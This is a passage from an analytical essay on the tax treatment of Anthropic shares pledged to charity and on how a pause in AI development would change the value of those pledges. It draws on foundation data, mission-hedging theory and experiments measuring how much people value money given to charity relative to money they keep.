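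Giving the same shares to a donor-advised fund, which counts as a public charity, avoids that tax and qualifies for the deduction described earlier. The deduction is slightly less generous from 2026, because donors can deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and each dollar deducted saves people in the top tax bracket 35 cents instead of 37.

The table is for an employee with $1 million of shares that were worth $100,000 when they acquired them. It leaves out state tax, the 0.5% rule and the match.

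| | Sells first and gives the cash | Gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on the gain | $214,200 | None |
| Charity receives | $785,800 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of the deduction to the donor | $275,000 | $350,000 |

Anthropic's programme matches gifts of shares, which adds to the tax incentive for donors to keep their pledged shares until they can transfer them. After the transfer, there is almost no tax reason to delay selling, because public charities pay no tax on the sale and private foundations pay only 1.39% of the gain. The cheapest way for donors to protect their causes from a fall in the share price is to give early and ask the fund to sell at once.

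The deduction also gives the donor a personal stake in pledged shares until the transfer, because a lower share price means a smaller deduction. The earlier worked example left this out. Suppose the price falls by $10 before the transfer. An employee with 100,000 shares and no pledge loses $1 million before tax, or about $762,000 after the federal tax they would have paid on selling. An employee who has pledged half loses $381,000 after tax on the shares they keep and $175,000 in tax savings on the pledged shares, for a total of $556,000. Pledging half the shares therefore cuts this employee's personal stake by 27%.

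That calculation assumes the employee can use the whole deduction, but many cannot. Donors can deduct gifts of shares to public charities only up to 30% of their income each year, and can carry any excess forward for five more years. Someone who gives 50,000 shares worth $4.15 million would need about $13.8 million in income over six years to deduct the full amount. For donors who have reached the limit, a somewhat lower share price doesn't reduce their tax savings, so the pledge does halve their personal stake.

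The value of the deduction is fixed on the day of the transfer. If the share price falls the next week, the donor keeps the tax saving and the charity bears the loss. The donor's personal interest in the shares therefore ends at the transfer, but their charitable stake lasts until the fund sells.

The listing made private foundations more attractive to the founders. A donor who gives a private company's shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what they paid for the shares, which for a founder is close to nothing. If the shares are publicly traded, the donor can deduct their market value, up to 20% of the donor's income. Few founders would ever have enough income to deduct $16 billion, so their main tax benefit would be avoiding tax on the gain, which could come to $3.8 billion in federal tax alone if they sold the shares first.

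### What executives' foundations did with donated shares

The best evidence on how donors handle such gifts comes from chief executives in other industries. Yermack (2008), in *Deductio ad absurdum*, studied 150 gifts of company shares that 89 chairmen and chief executives of American public companies made to their own family foundations between mid-2003 and the end of 2005. Each gift was worth at least $1 million, and together they came to about $670 million. Yermack found them by matching the executives' reports to the securities regulator with the foundations' tax filings.

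The median foundation held 58% of its assets in the donor's own company. The median was 63% among foundations less than five years old and 55% among older ones. The richest donors' foundations were often the least diversified. Seven of the executives owned more than $1 billion of their company's stock. Six of their foundations reported the share of assets held in that company, and for three of them it was at least 98%.

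Yermack concluded that foundations sell donated shares very slowly, although charities are usually advised to spread their investments. One attraction of keeping the shares is that the executive who donated them can, as a trustee, keep voting them.

The 58% is weaker evidence of slow selling than it looks, because it comes from each foundation's filing for the latest year in which it had received a large gift of shares. The median gift was $2.9 million, more than half of the median foundation's total assets of $5.2 million, and executives made more of their gifts in December than in any other month. Many foundations could therefore have shown a high concentration at the end of the year because the shares had just arrived. These foundations were poorly diversified at that point, but the figure doesn't measure how long they stayed that way.

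A foundation that sold shares only to fund its payouts would stay exposed to the company's share price for a long time. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year and received no new ones, it would still hold 60% of them after ten years and would take about thirteen and a half years to sell half. The median foundation in Yermack's sample gave away 4% of its assets a year.

Anthropic's founders have less reason than these executives to keep donated shares for their voting power, since they control the special share. But a founder who expects the price to keep rising might still tell a foundation to hold its shares, believing this would leave more money for its causes.

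The timing of the gifts also suggests that many executives looked after their own interests while giving. On average, their companies' shares rose about 3% relative to the market in the month before the gift and fell about 3% in the month after. Shares lagged the market after about 60% of gifts and beat it after 40%, so Yermack estimated that donors had deliberately timed one gift in five. Some donors probably knew that bad news was coming. Others may have backdated their gifts to a day when the price was high. Avci and Schipani, in *Insider Giving*, found signs of both practices among large shareholders in records of American share transactions going back to 1986.

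A donor who gives shares just before the price falls gets a deduction at the high price, and the charity bears the loss unless it sells straight away. An insider who learned that Anthropic was about to pause could in principle time a gift this way. The rules have become stricter since Yermack's study. Since 2023, company insiders have had to report gifts of shares within two business days, which makes backdating much harder. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also warned that a gift made with inside knowledge can break the law.

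### Swapping donated shares for outside donors' cash

While Anthropic was still private, Manifund (2025), a platform that connects donors with charitable projects, proposed a way for its staff to fund charities without waiting for a sale. An Anthropic employee would trade donated shares for cash that an outside donor had set aside for charity.

In Manifund's example, an employee gives $25,000 of Anthropic shares when investors value the company at $60 billion. The 3-to-1 match brings the gift to $100,000. An outside donor gives Manifund $100,000 in cash, and the two swap donations. The employee can immediately direct the cash to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, while the outside donor waits for the shares to be sold. If the shares have risen fivefold by a listing in 2028, Manifund sells them and the donor chooses where to send the $500,000.

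Manifund gave several reasons why an employee might agree to the swap while expecting the shares to rise. Some chances to do good are available only now, since a new organisation takes years to build. If Anthropic succeeds, its staff will have so much to give that an early dollar will be worth more than a later one. The swap would also protect some of the employee's giving if Anthropic did badly or the employee came to care about different things. The outsider would have more to give if Anthropic did well, which was otherwise hard to arrange while the company was private.

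None of these reasons concerns conflicts of interest, but a swap would affect those conflicts. The same number of shares would still be waiting to go to charity, but a low price would threaten the causes of someone with no say in how fast Anthropic scales. If the two donors support the same causes, though, the employee gains little independence, because a lower price would still hurt the work the employee cares about. Drake Thomas made this point when he said that his colleagues' gifts already tied his causes to Anthropic.

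The swap would have been expensive protection. Anthropic's value rose 25-fold, from $60 billion in the example to about $1.5 trillion at the listing. Each share gained less because the company had issued new ones, but even a tenfold gain would have turned the outsider's $100,000 into $1 million. An employee who saw a colleague miss out on that gain might be reluctant to sell early the next time.

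As of April 2025, Manifund still thought the proposal was important but reported that Anthropic was not very interested and was arranging something else with donor-advised funds. Once the lockup ends, a fund can sell its shares on the Nasdaq and no longer needs an outside donor to trade with. The proposal remains more useful for staff of companies whose shares aren't publicly traded.

### The Public Benefit Fund's growth rule

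The company-owned Public Benefit Fund could stay tied to the share price longer than any employee's gift, because Anthropic has set no timetable for paying money out. The fund can also grow faster than the share price, because the board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value. The first threshold would be $124.50 a share if the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported. Anthropic mentioned only "a set baseline" when it announced the rule.

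The extra 2% would be about 338.7 million shares. The fund would then own 40% more shares at a price 50% higher, so its value would be

1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1

times what it was at the listing.

| Share price | Shares in the fund | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| $83, at the listing | 846.8 million | $70 billion |
| $124.50, before the board adds shares | 846.8 million | $105 billion |
| $124.50, after the board adds 2% | 1,185.5 million | $148 billion |
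| Back to $83 after that | 1,185.5 million | $98 billion |

The stock traded at roughly $120 on 4 December and needed to rise only another 3% or 4% to reach the $124.50 threshold. The fund's original shares were worth about $102 billion at that price. Reaching the threshold would add less than $4 billion to their value, but it would also allow the board to contribute shares worth $42 billion. Other shareholders would bear the cost of that contribution, as they do with the match.

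The board doesn't have to add anything. Several details could also change these numbers. The rule refers to the company's value, which can rise without the share price rising if Anthropic issues new shares, for example to buy another business. The next threshold is also unclear. It would be $166 a share if each step adds half of the original baseline, or $186.75 if each step is 50% above the previous one. Anthropic has promised to publish more about these milestones in the coming months.

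The last row of the table assumes that the fund keeps any shares the board has added, even if the price falls again. A pause that returned the price to $83 would then leave the fund with $98 billion if it came after the board had added shares, but only $70 billion if it came before. An employee who cares about displaced workers, whom the fund may help, would have a reason to prefer the later pause, because it would leave the fund with $28 billion more.

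## What a pause would do to donors' giving budgets

Until charities sell their donated Anthropic shares, a pause that lowers the share price also lowers what donors can give. The loss could be a few percent or well over half, depending on which companies stop and for how long.

About 3 billion Anthropic shares are promised to charity, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. The table shows what charities would lose if a pause cut the price by a hypothetical 30%, from $83 to $58.10.

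| Shares | Number | Where the number comes from | Value at $83 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | 80% of Sataua's count of their holdings | $112 billion | $34 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | Anthropic's S-1 | $70 billion | $21 billion |
| Match | 550 million | Minimum reserve in the S-1 | $46 billion | $14 billion |
| Staff pledges | 240 million | TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion at $95 a share | $20 billion | $6 billion |
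| All | 3 billion | | $248 billion | $75 billion |

The number of shares that staff have pledged is the least certain figure in this estimate. The earlier range of 183 million to 550 million shares would put the total loss between $73 billion and $82 billion. The founders' number is more certain, but they could withdraw their pledges, which make up nearly half of the total.

The same fall would cost charities about $5 million of the $16.6 million they stood to receive from the employee who joined in 2022 and pledged 50,000 of 100,000 shares.

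### Four kinds of pause

A company's shares are worth what investors would pay today for all its future profits. A pause can delay those profits, and it can also let rivals take some of them for good. If V is the value before the pause, t the delay in years, r the yearly return investors demand and l the fraction of profits lost to rivals, the value afterwards is

V · (1 − l) / (1 + r)^t

For illustration, the next table assumes that investors demand a 10% annual return and that a company stopping alone for a year would lose a quarter of its future profits to rivals.

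| Kind of pause | Fall in the share price | Loss to charities |
|---|---|---|
| One wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2% | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| Four such waits | 6% to 9% | $15 billion to $22 billion |
| All leading companies stop for a year | 9% | $23 billion |
| Anthropic stops alone for a year | 32% | $79 billion |
| A halt with no end date | 65% | $163 billion |

The mildest case is the one Amodei has proposed to lawmakers, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. During the wait, developers could keep selling their existing models and using their computers to serve customers. Rivals under the same law would gain no advantage. The loss in share value depends mainly on how many waits investors expect. Those who think AI will soon produce a new generation of models every few months would expect many, and would mark the shares down more.

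If all the leading companies stopped for a year, their customers would have no better model to switch to. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). It could keep growing during a pause as more businesses adopted the models already on sale. But the longer the pause lasted, the more time companies outside the agreement would have to catch up and undercut the leaders' prices.

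Computing costs would be a heavier burden. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about ten years of revenue at October's pace. The company could use part of this capacity to serve customers and rent out the rest. But if every leading company stopped training at once, they would all have spare capacity and few would want to rent it.

A company that stopped alone could rent its spare computers to rivals, though this would help them pull further ahead. Losing customers would be a bigger problem. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in the third quarter of 2026, when many users thought its models had slipped relative to OpenAI's. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue grew 45% that quarter, which counted as disappointing for Anthropic. Customers can also switch easily. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came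 through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which also compete with it, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

In June 2026, Anthropic argued against stopping alone because this would only change who leads the field, as Quartz (2026) reported. It said a credible slowdown needed several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop and be able to check on one another. The company also wrote that month that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

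This argument may well be right, but it is also convenient for shareholders and for charities that hold shares, because in the table stopping alone costs more than three times as much as stopping together. An employee who supports only a coordinated pause could be motivated by safety, malaria programmes or their own savings, and would make the same argument to colleagues in each case.

Anthropic told investors something similar in its S-1. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but wants other slowdown measures to apply across the industry. He also reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Investors who believe this would expect a pause by Anthropic alone to cost far more than a quarter of future profits.

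Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could therefore accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, even though donors and charities would bear part of the loss.

A halt with no end date would leave investors with only the existing business. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and, without the cost of training new models, 30% of it was profit. If investors paid 20 times that profit, the company would be worth $486 billion, or about $29 for each of its 16.9 billion fully diluted shares. The price could fall much further if Anthropic still had to pay for computing it no longer needed, or if rivals did not halt.

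The reason for the halt would matter too. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If the company announced a halt on those grounds, investors might also sell because its leaders had lost confidence in the technology itself.

A pause could also protect the share price by preventing a disaster. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, and a year's industry-wide pause would halve it. The chance that the shares survive would rise from 90% to 95%, which would add 5.6% to their value and offset more than half of the 9% cost of the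 delay. This reasoning applies only to accidents that ruin the company but leave its investors alive. Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the share price is a poor guide to that risk.

### How the shares moved when Anthropic slowed down

Before the listing, analysts mostly treated delay as a cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch for signs that stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit earnings from the most capable models.

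In the first real test, a pause seemed to increase donors' giving budgets. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). That increase of more than $14 a share added about $44 billion to the value of the shares promised to charity that day.

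정 reports the view that the delay made investors trust the company more. Bargain hunters may also have bought the stock, which had fallen below its offer price the week before. Shortly after trading began, 金融界 attributed an 8.9% rise to rumours that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Other traders were reacting to reports that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped the same day, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%.

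The technology sector was also rising. Alphabet gained 7.4% after an investment bank praised its Gemini model, and data on manufacturing and online shopping were better than expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The Nasdaq rose 1.45%, so the market's rise explains only a small part of Anthropic's gain.

Even without these distractions, the cost of the delay would have been hard to see in the day's trading. By the formula, a six-week delay to all future profits lowers a company's value by about 1%, or roughly a dollar a share at that Monday's opening price. Anthropic's stock had gained more than 10% on the previous trading day too, when no delay had been announced. The episode does show that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a catastrophe.

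By contrast, Anthropic's shares had fallen on 24 November, the day Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff doubted the safety of their companies' strongest models. But *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) reported that shares in Nvidia and other AI companies fell too. AI stocks had surged the day before and were giving up those gains.

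Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) lists high interest rates, doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify the investment, and Democratic midterm victories that could lead to tougher restrictions on the industry as worries that had unsettled the market all month. The last of these suggests that investors do expect some kinds of regulation to hurt AI companies, although nobody can separate its effect from those of the other two.

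The stock kept rising in early December, reaching a record close of $121.04 on 3 December, up from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). The Chinese technology site attributes the large swings partly to the small number of shares available for trading, and the latest rise partly to Anthropic's support for new encryption standards. Investors also expected the stock to join the Nasdaq 100, which would oblige some funds to buy it.

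The shares promised to charity gained about $142 billion in the six trading days between that low and that record, almost twice what they would lose in the hypothetical 30% fall. A donor who would resist a pause because it might cost charities $75 billion already accepts larger risks by leaving the money in Anthropic stock.

Two events before the listing suggest that investors care more about lost sales than delayed progress. In April 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion, the company decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. An article in Fortune (2026) suggested that this could pay off in the long run. By June, the valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, written for the data company PitchBook. Rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the increase, but withholding one model did not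 prevent it.

The US government did more damage that June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's shares, which then traded only privately, fell in response, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic’s Pre-IPO Shares Tumble After US Government Mandates Halt* (2026). The order applied to products that customers were already using and left rivals free to serve them, so it was closer to a halt at one company than to an industry-wide pause.

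### Whether a dollar does more good in a race or a pause

A 30% smaller budget would reduce the good charities do by less than 30%, because they would drop their weakest projects first. If that good grows with the square root of their spending, it would fall by about 16%.

A pause could also change how much good each dollar does. Malaria programmes would need money just as much with or without one, but the effect on AI safety funding depends on the work it pays for. Emergency work, such as defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks, may be worth more while companies race, since the danger is greater then, whereas slow research may be worth more in a pause because its results could arrive before the next generation of models.

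Donors who expect their money to do more good during a race have a reason to hold AI shares. Under this strategy, which the economist Roth Tran calls mission hedging, a foundation invests in companies whose activities it opposes so that it has more money when those activities increase. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) describes the aim as "aligning funding availability with need". A foundation fighting climate change, for example, might buy oil shares. If the world burns more oil than expected, the foundation will face a bigger problem but will also have more money to spend on it.

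In the published version, Roth Tran (2019) pointed out that such a foundation would deliberately keep a risk that ordinary investors remove by spreading their money over many companies. To justify that extra risk, the hedge has to do enough to provide money when the foundation needs it most.

Suppose a donor owns one Anthropic share. It will be worth $120 if the race continues and $60 if all the leading companies pause, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The donor could instead sell it now for $90. The table gives the expected units of good for three causes.

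| Good done by a dollar | Keep the share | Hold $90 in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units in a race, 1 in a pause | 150 | 135 |
| 1 unit in both | 90 | 90 |
| 1 unit in a race, 2 in a pause | 120 | 135 |

The share and the cash are worth the same on average, but in the first row the share does 11% more good because it pays most when money is most useful. In the last row, the donor should sell. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* gives the general rule that the right investment depends on whether a dollar does more good when the world is in a better state or a worse one. A donor who thinks safety research would achieve most during a pause wants assets that hold their value in a pause, and Anthropic shares are a bad choice for that purpose.

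For donors in the first row, hedging also weakens the charitable reason to oppose an industry-wide pause. The pause would cost them $60 a share, but each dollar would then do only one unit of good. A donor who valued the lost money at two units a dollar, as if the race were still on, would overstate the lost good by a factor of two.

The hedge fails if Anthropic pauses alone. Its shares might fall to $60 while the race continued elsewhere, so money would be as useful to the cause as ever. A donor who kept the share could then do 120 units of good, while one who held cash could do 180. Shares in several AI companies would be a better hedge, because a rival's gains would offset some of Anthropic's losses.

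*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* applies Roth Tran's idea to AI and reaches the conclusion in its title. In its model, the decision depends on how AI progress changes the usefulness of money, how unpredictable that progress is, and how closely an investment tracks it. Anthropic's stock tracks it poorly. Over six trading days in late November and early December, the stock rose by nearly two thirds from its low, without a comparable advance in AI. A donor who holds only this stock takes on a lot of risk unrelated to the pace of AI progress.

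### Profiting from what a donor fears

One objection to mission hedging is that a foundation that buys a company's shares might help it raise money more cheaply, rewarding the activity the donor wants to prevent. The American Economic Association (2019), in an article based on an interview with Roth Tran, says there is little evidence that individual foundations affect companies' finances when they trade shares with other investors. Roth Tran does not oppose divestment in general. A university, whose mission is not tied to the climate, may still have good reason to sell its oil shares to show disapproval.

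This reply is weaker for Anthropic's donors as a group. They have promised 3 billion shares, about three times as many as the company and its selling shareholders sold in the public offering. If charities kept all of these shares off the market, that would support the price and make it easier for Anthropic to pay staff and raise money with new shares.

The objection is also more serious for employees than for foundations because, as Carlsmith noted, influential employees can affect what the company does. An employee who keeps shares so that their causes will have more money in a race has a reason to let the race continue, and perhaps some power to do so, whereas a climate foundation cannot make the world burn more oil to raise the value of its endowment.

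A donor could avoid this by leaving the hedge to someone with no say at the company, as in the swap Manifund proposed. An employee who supports AI safety could also sell once the lockup ends and rely on outside donors to hold AI shares. The employee would give up the extra money that a race might bring, but a pause would no longer threaten the money set aside for their causes.

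## Whether people act on charity's money as they do on their own

A lower share price can influence donors through their charitable stake only if they care about a charity's losses somewhat as they do about their own. The altruistic weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the earlier tables were assumptions. Economists have come close to measuring such weights by giving people dull work, paying either the worker or a charity for it, and comparing how much they do in each case.

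### Pressing keys for the Red Cross

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each received $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for every pair of presses. The researchers published their design in advance, then split the workers at random into 18 groups of about 550, which differed only in the reward for a high score. The table shows seven of the groups.

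| Payment per 100 points | Recipient | Average score | Own pay that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,521 | – |
| 0.1 cents | The worker | 1,883 | 0.1 cents |
| 1 cent | The Red Cross | 1,907 | 0.13 cents |
| 10 cents | The Red Cross | 1,918 | 0.16 cents |
| 1 cent | The worker | 2,029 | 1 cent |
| 4 cents | The worker | 2,132 | 4 cents |
| 10 cents | The worker | 2,175 | 10 cents |

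Earning money for the Red Cross raised the average score by a quarter. But making the donation ten times as large added only 11 points, which could easily be chance, while a tenfold increase in workers' own pay added 146.

The last column converts these scores into something like an altruistic weight, meaning how much a cent for charity motivated workers relative to a cent for themselves. DellaVigna and Pope found that effort in this task rose with roughly the 33rd root of a worker's own pay. On that curve, one cent for the Red Cross motivated people about as much as 0.13 cents for themselves. Ten cents for the Red Cross motivated them about as much as 0.16 cents for themselves, a weight of only 0.016.

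These weights are rough because pay affects key-pressing so little that a small error in the average score changes the weight a lot. If the first Red Cross group's average had been 30 points higher, about one standard error, its weight would have been 0.21.

Even 0.21 is below the break-even weight of one quarter for Anthropic employees on the earlier terms. With a weight of 0.13, an employee who had pledged half of 100 shares would have the same interest in the share price as someone who owned 76 shares and had pledged none. With a weight of 0.016, the equivalent would be 53 shares. If staff resembled these workers, pledging would reduce their financial stake even with the 3-to-1 match, as people who think that giving removes the stake would expect.

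Before publishing, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the results. On average, the experts were almost exactly right about the smaller donation, but they expected the larger one to raise the score by about another 80 points. The view that pledged shares still give staff a stake similarly assumes that donors work or argue harder when more money for charity depends on it.

### When only the fact of the gift matters

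The key-pressing results fit warm glow, the enjoyment of giving, much better than pure altruism, in which donors care how much the charity receives.

This difference changes the formula for a donor's interest in the share price. The second term in (1 − p) + a·p·(1 + m) applies only if the donor values every dollar the charity receives. If the donor instead gets a fixed satisfaction from having given, a moderate fall in the price doesn't reduce it. The second term then disappears, leaving only 1 − p, the fraction of the shares the donor kept.

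A case between these extremes is also possible. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, varied the incentive to give in a real fundraiser. Among participants who said warm glow was their main motive, the glow grew with the size of the gift, but each extra dollar added less than the one before.

The employee in the example above pledged 50,000 of 100,000 shares on the earlier terms, so charities stand to receive $16.6 million at the offer price. Suppose the gift is worth as much to this employee as $4.15 million of their own money, the amount they gave up before tax. The table shows what they would lose if the share price halved.

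| How the value of the gift depends on its size | Loss on the shares kept | Loss on the gift, in the employee's own dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| With its square root | $2.1 million | $1.2 million | $3.3 million |
| Not at all | $2.1 million | Nothing | $2.1 million |

Without a pledge, the employee would lose $4.2 million. In this example, the pledge therefore leaves a pure altruist's stake unchanged, cuts the stake of Carpenter's kind of donor by about a fifth, and halves the stake of someone who enjoys only the fact of giving. The last row can't hold for every share price, because if the shares became worthless there would be no gift, so even this donor would have a reason to fear a collapse.

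Warm glow also weakens Drake Thomas's argument about colleagues' gifts, because people who mainly enjoy their own giving get little from what others give.

### Data entry with a donation attached

A smaller experiment in Britain also found that people were indifferent to the size of the donation. For *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014) hired 320 students at the University of Southampton to type details of academic articles into an online database. The students worked from their own computers for four one-hour sessions within a week. They earned £20 for finishing, plus 2.5p for each correct entry in the first session. They averaged 82 correct entries in that session.

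In later sessions, some students also earned money for a charity of their choice. For one group the donation was either a fixed £10 or 10p an entry, and for another it was 5p or 15p an entry. These donations raised productivity by about 13%, with no reliable difference between the amounts or between fixed and per-entry donations.

Raising the students' own pay from 2.5p to 5p increased output by almost 10%, although this could have been chance, and raising it to 7.5p increased the number of correct entries by 17%. At 10p there was no further gain. Some students may therefore have been working about as fast as they could, which would hide any response to a larger donation. The students who had been in the faster half in the first session responded to neither higher pay nor donations. Among the slower half, donations raised productivity by 30%, and 5p an entry for charity worked about as well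 as an extra 5p for the student.

That last result suggests a much higher altruistic weight than the Red Cross experiment does, at least for small sums. But a 15p donation had no more effect than a 5p one, so the weight must have fallen as the donation grew.

In the final session, the students who had worked for charity chose how to split 10p per entry between themselves and a charity. The researchers doubled whatever a student gave up, so the charity received 2p for each penny, just as a charity receives two shares for each one pledged on Anthropic's later terms. Fifty-two percent gave something. They gave up 3.7p on average, and the most common choices were to give nothing and to give half.

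A student with a fixed altruistic weight would have kept everything if the weight was below one half and given everything if it was above. Many students instead kept some and gave some. They seem to have valued the first pennies they gave at more than half as much as pennies they kept, and later pennies at less than half, which is what Carpenter's falling warm glow would produce. A donor's stake in the share price depends on the lower weight, because a moderate fall in the price removes only the last dollars of the gift.

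### Small rewards and larger ones

People sometimes work harder for charity than for themselves, but mainly when the pay is low. In *Working for the "warm glow"*, Imas (2014) had participants squeeze a device that measures grip strength. Squeezing harder earned more money, at either a low or a high rate, for either the participant or charity. At the low rate, people squeezed harder for charity. The high rate increased the effort people made for themselves but not for charity, so the difference disappeared.

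In other accounts, people worked slightly harder for their own pay than for charity at the high rate. UK Fundraising (2014) reported from a talk by Imas that people offered a much larger incentive worked harder when it benefited them directly. All the accounts agree that a bigger reward made people work harder only when they kept it themselves. Participants seemed to know this, since they chose to work for charity when the rate was low and for themselves when it was high.

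Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Sánchez (2016), in *The effect of charitable giving on workers' performance*, found an even clearer reversal in office work. Participants entered data for an hour at 12 cents a record, then could stay for up to half an hour more. The extra work paid 8 cents a record, 2 cents or nothing, and in some groups the money went to charity. People did more extra work at 8 cents when they kept the money, but at 2 cents they did more for charity, and more of them stayed.

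One explanation is that 2 cents is hardly worth having. Charness and colleagues saw little difference between people who earned 2 cents a record for themselves and people who earned nothing. A small donation can still feel like a good deed, so charity motivates people more than personal pay when both sums are trivial. When the personal reward is worth having, people put themselves first more often.

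Anthropic staff's equity is not trivial, so these experiments suggest that they would respond more strongly to the value of the shares they keep than to the value of the shares they give away. This supports the view that giving shares away weakens their financial stake in scaling.

### Electric shocks for larger donations

A recent experiment suggests the opposite. Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people at Johns Hopkins University whether they would accept an unpleasant electric shock in exchange for a donation to a charity of their choice. The donation ranged from nothing to $20 in steps of $4, and the researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's tolerance. In one phase, participants could also earn up to $10 for themselves. Each participant faced 210 offers, and the computer picked one from each phase to carry out.

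Participants accepted more shocks when the charity would receive more. There were few of them, but they made 6,492 choices in total, enough to show that the size of a donation can affect whether someone will put up with something unpleasant.

These results may differ from the earlier ones because people faced a different kind of decision. A worker pressing keys chooses a pace and may never think about how much each press is worth to the Red Cross. Steward and colleagues made their participants accept or refuse a specific sum. A debate over a pause would be more like the second situation, especially if somebody pointed out that charities could lose $75 billion. Being able to compare several amounts probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because some of the Southampton students worked for both 5p and 15p donations and treated them alike.

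This experiment supports the view that pledged shares are still a stake, but an increase in the donation had less effect on participants' choices when they were also earning money for themselves. Participants were sometimes no more likely to accept the donation plus $2 of personal pay than the donation alone.

The formula adds the personal stake to the charitable one. If earning money for themselves makes people less attentive to what a charity receives, the sum is too high for employees who keep many of their shares. Employees who have given nearly everything away might think about their causes more, since they would have little personal gain to distract them.

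### People who volunteer to give

Most of these experiments assigned people to work for charity, whereas employees who pledge shares have chosen to give. That choice matters because many people avoid situations where they might feel they should be generous.

Schwartz, Keenan and colleagues (2017), in *Opting-in to Prosocial Incentives*, tested this with a recycling campaign. They delivered letters to 1,000 apartments, offering a reward to households that brought recycling to a collection point, and analysed the 951 households that had collected their letters. Some letters offered $2.50, $12.50 or $25 in cash. Others offered the same amounts with the option of donating the money to an environmental cause.

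| Reward | Households that recycled, cash only | Households that recycled, cash with the option to donate |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| $12.50 | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| $25 | 13.0% | 0% |

The option to donate reduced participation, even though it took nothing away from anyone. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people stayed at home to avoid choosing between keeping the money and donating it. Only about seven households took part in the groups with the option, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a second experiment with 1,345 online workers produced a similar pattern. Fewer people took on an extra task when it came with an optional donation than when they simply kept what they earned, and the fewest did when all the money would go to charity. Among those who accepted, people working for charity worked harder when the reward was small.

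The recycling results suggest that some Anthropic staff who stay out of the matching programme prefer not to think about giving, and that those who joined care more about charity than a random sample of people would. In Southampton, students who had volunteered in the previous year responded more to donations than those who had not. The average weights that people in these experiments put on charity's money are therefore probably too low for employees who pledge.

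The key-pressing estimates may be far too low for followers of effective altruism, because the participants had only ten minutes and no particular interest in the Red Cross. A person who has spent years comparing the cost of bed nets is unlikely to find a $2 million gift as satisfying as a $16 million one. For such donors, pledged shares could plausibly still be a stake.

### Loyalty without shares

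Employees may want their company to do well even if neither they nor their favourite charities would gain. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016) hired 446 people for a one-off job and varied both the workers' pay and how much the employer gained from the work. The workers cared substantially about benefiting the employer, although they had no prospect of being hired again. As with charity, they seemed to respond to their work being useful, not to how much it earned the employer.

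If people feel some loyalty after a few hours, staff who have spent years at Anthropic probably feel much more. This supports the view that pledges change little, because loyalty remains whether an employee keeps the shares, donates them or never accepts any.

A donation match could even strengthen employees' attachment to the company. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that donations made their students work harder by leading them to see the job as work with a social purpose rather than ordinary paid work. Productivity rose most in the session in which students chose the split between themselves and charity. An employee who directs $16.6 million to charity through Anthropic's programme might likewise feel closer to the company and find it harder to believe that its work is dangerous. This effect wouldn't depend on the share price, so selling the donated shares quickly wouldn't reduce it.

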